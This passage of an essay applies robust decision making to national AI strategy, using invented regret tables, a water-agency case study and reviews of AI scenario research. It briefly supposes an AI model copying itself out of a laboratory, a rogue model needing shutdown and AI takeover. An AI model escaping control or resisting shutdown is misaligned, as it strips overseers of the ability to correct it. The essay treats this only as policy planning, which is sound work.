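The third step, scenario discovery, looks for a short description of the 15 futures in which Pace fails, because a minister can't do much with a list of them. A good description here is "a lead of five months or less, and a rival that keeps at least 80 per cent of its speed". Fifteen futures fit this description, and Pace fails in 12 of them. Analysts judge a description by its density, the share of the futures fitting it that are failures, and by its coverage, the share of all failures that fit it. Both are 12 out of 15 here, or 80 per cent. Narrowing the description to a lead of at most four months and a rival that keeps at least 90 per cent of its speed would raise the density to 100 per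 cent, but only 8 of the 15 failures would fit it. The pattern is easy to see on a grid when there are two uncertainties, but a statistical program has to search for it when there are twenty.

Finally, the parties revise the strategy and test it again. Cutting the slowdown to six months reduces the failures from 15 to 6, but it also halves the time gained for safety work, from six months to three. The calculation doesn't settle whether this trade-off is worthwhile, but it gives the two groups a more specific question to argue about than whether a slowdown is too risky for the country.

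### A water agency's plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a part of Southern California where towns were rapidly replacing farmland. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

Lempert and colleagues ran the agency's original plan through 200 futures that differed in the climate, the agency's success in meeting its recycling and groundwater goals, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. Managers and local people discussed the results in workshops. The agency itself defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above the best estimate behind the plan.

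| Plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan, fixed for 25 years | About 120 |
| The same first steps, with a review every five years and corrective action if the gap between supply and demand passes a preset threshold | About 30 |
| The same reviews, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, starting at once | 25 |

Only three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and only in combination. The plan became too expensive when precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. The agency chose the third plan. Adopting every listed improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

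Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build support for the plan even among people who were doubtful about climate change. This is the most encouraging result for AI, where the parties also disagree about the danger. Presumably doubters found the plan easier to accept because it put off some measures until the reviews showed they were needed.

These failures occur in a model, though, and the people reporting them developed the method. Nobody has compared the agency's later costs with those of a similar agency that planned in the usual way. Most of the improvement also depends on assuming that managers will notice in time that the gap is growing and that their customers will then let them spend the money. In a 2019 chapter, Lempert lists more extensive evaluation of RDM's impact and effectiveness among the work still to be done.

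RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance better illustrates how the method exposes an assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent, along with 16 other quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment above zero.

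Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say their work contributed significantly to the debate, but that doesn't show Congress would have voted differently without it. Still, the hidden premise was real, and AI policy has a similar one. An Accelerate plan that relies on liability to keep companies careful assumes that a future government would let a leading AI company go bankrupt after a disaster.

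### The three strategies in four futures

Suppose the government reduces its uncertainties to two: whether AI advances slowly or fast, and whether safeguards keep up or lag behind. The three groups score each strategy out of 100 in each of the four resulting futures. The scores are invented and are not evidence for any real strategy.

Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy for that future. It appears in brackets after each score.

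| | Slow, keeping up | Slow, lagging | Fast, keeping up | Fast, lagging | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 70 (20) | 70 (5) | 65 (30) | 60 (0) | 30 |
| Accelerate | 90 (0) | 60 (15) | 95 (0) | 5 (55) | 55 |
| Resilience | 85 (5) | 75 (0) | 80 (15) | 40 (20) | 20 |

Accelerate is the best strategy in two futures but disastrous in another. Resilience is the best in only one, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best strategy, so its maximum regret is the lowest. The minimax-regret rule selects the strategy with the lowest maximum regret and doesn't require probabilities. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), planners of infrastructure investment sometimes use this rule under the name Least Worst Regret.

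The choice depends most on Resilience's score of 40 in the last future. If that score falls below 30, Resilience's regret there rises above 30, and Pace becomes the strategy with the smallest maximum regret. Any other Resilience score would have to fall by more than 15 points to change the choice. The load-bearing assumption is therefore how well defences work against fast AI with weak safeguards. The groups can now investigate that assumption instead of arguing about AI in general. For example, they could hire a team to attack a copy of a hospital's network with the best available AI agents, before and after the hospital improves its defences.

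Probabilities can come in at this point, as a test of the choice. Call the chance of the last future *p* and suppose the other three are equally likely. The average scores are then

- Pace: 68.3 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p*
- Accelerate: 81.7 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p*
- Resilience: 80 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p*

Accelerate has the best average if *p* is below about 4.5 per cent, Pace if it is above about 37 per cent, and Resilience in between. Two officials who put the chance at 6 and 35 per cent would both choose Resilience, so settling their disagreement would not change the choice. Two officials who put it at 2 and 6 per cent disagree much less, but the first would choose Accelerate and the second Resilience.

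Other rules give different results. Maximin ranks strategies by their worst score, which is 60 for Pace, 5 for Accelerate and 40 for Resilience, so it selects Pace. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents maximin and minimax regret as the two most prominent criteria when nobody knows the true state of the world, and notes that interesting cases rarely have a single best rule. RDM studies often count the futures in which a strategy performs acceptably, as the water agency did. If the minimum acceptable score is 50, Pace passes in all four futures and the others in three. If it is 75, Resilience passes in three, Accelerate in two and Pace in none. Someone has to set this minimum, and the Pace group will want a lower one than the Accelerate group.

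More oddly, regret depends on the options nobody chooses. Suppose the government adds a ban on frontier training that scores 20 in the first three futures and 85 in the last. The ban's largest regret is 75, so the rule rejects it. But the ban raises the best score in the last future from 60 to 85, which increases Resilience's regret there from 20 to 45. Pace's largest regret stays at 30, so Pace now wins. A campaigner who understood this could propose a ban to get a slowdown. The government should therefore agree on the list of strategies before it sees any scores, and check whether removing an option changes the result.

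### Deciding in advance when to switch

All three rows of the table are fixed plans, but the water agency gained most by giving up a fixed plan. Adaptive pathways are a way to plan in advance how a strategy will change. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting the goals, which other actions would still be possible by then, and how long those would take to prepare. They draw the result as a map of branching routes and tie each change of route to a signpost with a preset threshold.

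A government could begin with Resilience and switch to Pace if outside evaluators found that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Suppose monitoring lowers the score by 2 points in every future, and the switch comes early enough to raise the score in the last future from 40 to 52. The largest regret is then 17, slightly better than under plain Resilience. If the warning comes too late to help, the score in the last future is 38 and the largest regret is 22. If a false alarm leads the government to slow training in the third future, where safeguards were keeping up, and its score there drops to 70, the largest regret is 25. On these numbers, the adaptive plan is better than plain Resilience only if the signpost is both early and reliable.

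Preparation time matters as much as the signpost. If training evaluators takes nine months and the signpost gives six months' warning, the government can't take the Pace route in time unless it started training them before the warning.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around the forecast date. It suggests that planners who expect slow progress revise their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These triggers are much more concrete than "signs of rapid progress", but the second still needs a definition. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent, for example, counts the work that Claude "led", and another company could count differently. It would be best to agree on the measure while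 the figure is still well below the threshold, because later the parties will know which definition suits them.

A preset switch also works only if nobody can quietly change it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company may have had good reasons, but a government whose plan relied on that pause would have lost one of its routes because of the company's decision.

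### What researchers have done and proposed for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI strategy. The closest completed work builds scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, reviewed several examples and sorted them by how many uncertainties they combine. Combining three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe gives nine scenarios, which a person can think through one at a time. According to the review, the usual limit for this kind of reasoning is four to six uncertainties.

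Hua and Belfield reached that limit in a study of whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. The uncertainties they considered combine into 486 scenarios, so they mostly examined each uncertainty separately. Convergence Analysis points out that this can miss how uncertainties interact. AGI in 20 years may seem safer than AGI in 5 when timing is considered alone, but if alignment is easy, the earlier date might be preferable because the benefits come sooner.

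Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values in total, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis objects that the four scenarios can predict no better than the experts do. The scenarios are also limited as tests of a strategy because they leave out futures the experts don't expect, which is where an unexamined assumption is most likely to fail.

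At a thousand combinations a second, a computer could check all fifteen million in just over four hours. But a combination such as "fast progress, private developers, no international agreement" only describes a world, and someone still has to model what a strategy would do in it. Clarke and colleagues have come closer to such a model with a map of 26 factors that influence each other and the chance of an existential catastrophe. An analyst could represent a strategy as a change to one of the factors. Convergence Analysis considers the map fragile because it has to get a complicated and unprecedented chain of causes right at the outset.

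The other works on AI mostly recommend a method. Reddel's *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post based on a 2022 conference talk, shows policy researchers how to use simulations that keep several goals separate to find the futures in which a policy is most vulnerable, and then to find policies that still work in those futures. A 2026 post proposes building software for this, an open model that would generate tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to their own plans. The post concedes that think tanks may have no time for the model, and that organisations sharing it could all overlook the same thing. The second risk is serious because the organisations' plans currently fail for different reasons.

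In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) observes that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. The triggers in these policies are internal to each company and deal with one type of hazard at a time. Mengesha asks what would happen if, for example, a model copied itself out of a laboratory but then failed to improve itself. No company's policy specifies who should do what in that case, so the people responsible would be discussing it for the first time during the crisis.

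The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Laboratories, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company might have to post a bond that it would forfeit if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing.

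The registry is still only a proposal, but it suits deep uncertainty well because two companies can disclose what they would do after a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is. It would also reveal assumptions about other people's behaviour, which are hard to find from inside one organisation. If a power company's plan relies on the laboratory switching off a rogue model within an hour and the laboratory's plan allows a day, the registry would show the mismatch. Mengesha expects firms to resist, since vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

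Generative AI may make it easier to turn stakeholders' descriptions into models. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant do this in four steps: identify the uncertainties, decisions, relationships and goals in a written description, restate the problem from different stakeholders' viewpoints, combine these versions into one model, and write the program. People checked every step and asked for corrections. The team tried the procedure on two hypothetical problems, lake pollution and bidding in an electricity market, and got acceptable programs after a few corrections.

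The trial shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers already had in mind, since they judged the output by whether it matched a full description of the problem. A real dispute over AI would have no agreed description to match. The researchers also chose the faster version of ChatGPT partly because the "Thinking" version kept adding components that the description didn't mention. Those additions were a nuisance in a textbook problem, but when a government is choosing an AI strategy, one of them might be the missing assumption, so somebody would have to check them.

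*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to assess policies on a scale that its authors think would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. The number of futures may be misleading, because a thousand written by one language model may share an unstated premise. Anyone using such a set should therefore have people from opposing camps write a few dozen more.

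AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by writing one plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group says many proposals for dealing with AGI run into difficulties with this test. A detailed story can reveal that a plan needs a law no parliament would pass in time, which a table of scores would hide. But the writer chooses which future to describe, so a proposal that works in one story may fail in another. A government could use the stories to find relationships that its model lacks, then add them and run the model again.

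Like RDM, Frelinger and Mueller's plan for resilience aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, but they argue for it without testing it in a model.

### Ranges, models and worst cases

An obvious complaint about RDM is that it replaces one assumption with another, since the analyst assumes that the lead is between 1 and 12 months instead of assuming that it is eight. If she had extended the range to 24, there would be 144 futures with the same 15 failures, and Pace's failure rate would have fallen from 21 to 10 per cent without any change in the world. So the 120 failures in the water study do not mean that the original plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing.

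Widening the range changes the conditions for failure less than it changes the count of failures. Pace still fails only when the lead is five months or less, however many long leads the analyst adds. A range that is too narrow does more harm, because if the shortest lead considered were six months, the analysis would find no failures. The groups should therefore let whoever is most worried about an uncertainty set the end of its range, and rely more on the conditions for failure than on the count.

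The lack of a validated model of AI development is harder to deal with. The water study had established modelling software and measurable rainfall. RDM's defenders can reply that the model only has to connect assumptions with consequences, not predict, and that RAND had no validated model of Congress either. That answer works when analysts know which relationship they are unsure of and can vary it, but not when they have left the relationship out. The formula for the lead omits espionage, so no number of runs would show that a rival could steal the leader's models. Lempert's advice to use several models at once is the best available protection, especially if people who disagree about AI build them separately.

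Implausible futures can also determine the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* describes how a rule that looks only at the worst outcome can choose the option that is least bad in a disaster, even if the options hardly differ there. If we added a fifth future in which AI causes a catastrophe under every strategy, with scores of 2 for Pace, 1 for Resilience and 0 for Accelerate, maximin would select Pace because of a single point. Regret avoids this problem because the differences are tiny. When the differences are large, however, an implausible future can still affect the choice too much, because regret treats the fast, lagging future the same whether its chance is one in three or one in a million.

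One response is to give every future the same weight. With the four original futures, Resilience averages 70, Pace 66 and Accelerate 63. But the results then depend on how the analyst divides up the futures. If she splits the last one into accidents, misuse and takeover by AI, with the same scores in each, there are six futures and half the weight falls on the dangerous ones. Pace then has the highest average at 64, and the next highest is 60. Counting the futures in which a strategy is acceptable has the same weakness, because it implicitly treats all futures as equally likely.

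Using a threshold is more sensible. A government then only has to judge whether the chance of the last future is above 4.5 per cent, rather than estimate it exactly. People may still disagree, but they can say whether they think the chance is above or below the threshold and why. A future that nearly everyone puts at one in a million no longer affects the decision.

Critics also suspect that favouring robustness just means being cautious. The fishery experiment partly supports them, since people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. But which strategy looks cautious depends on which disasters are on the list. If a fifth future is added in which a rival that gets ahead dominates for decades, and Pace scores 10 there, Accelerate 80 and Resilience 50, then Pace's largest regret rises to 70, worse than Accelerate's 55. Safety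 researchers and defence officials should therefore both add to the list before anyone assigns a score.

Delay is a more serious danger than caution. A plan to monitor and adapt is easy to agree on because it lets people postpone their disagreement. In the lake problem that Pei and colleagues used, a town profits from activities that pollute its lake. The lake partly cleans itself, but the damage becomes irreversible once pollution passes a threshold. A town that waits for unmistakable evidence may get it only after that point. A government that adopts an adaptive plan should therefore give "wait for a clearer sign" its own row in the table and score it in the futures where the sign comes too late.
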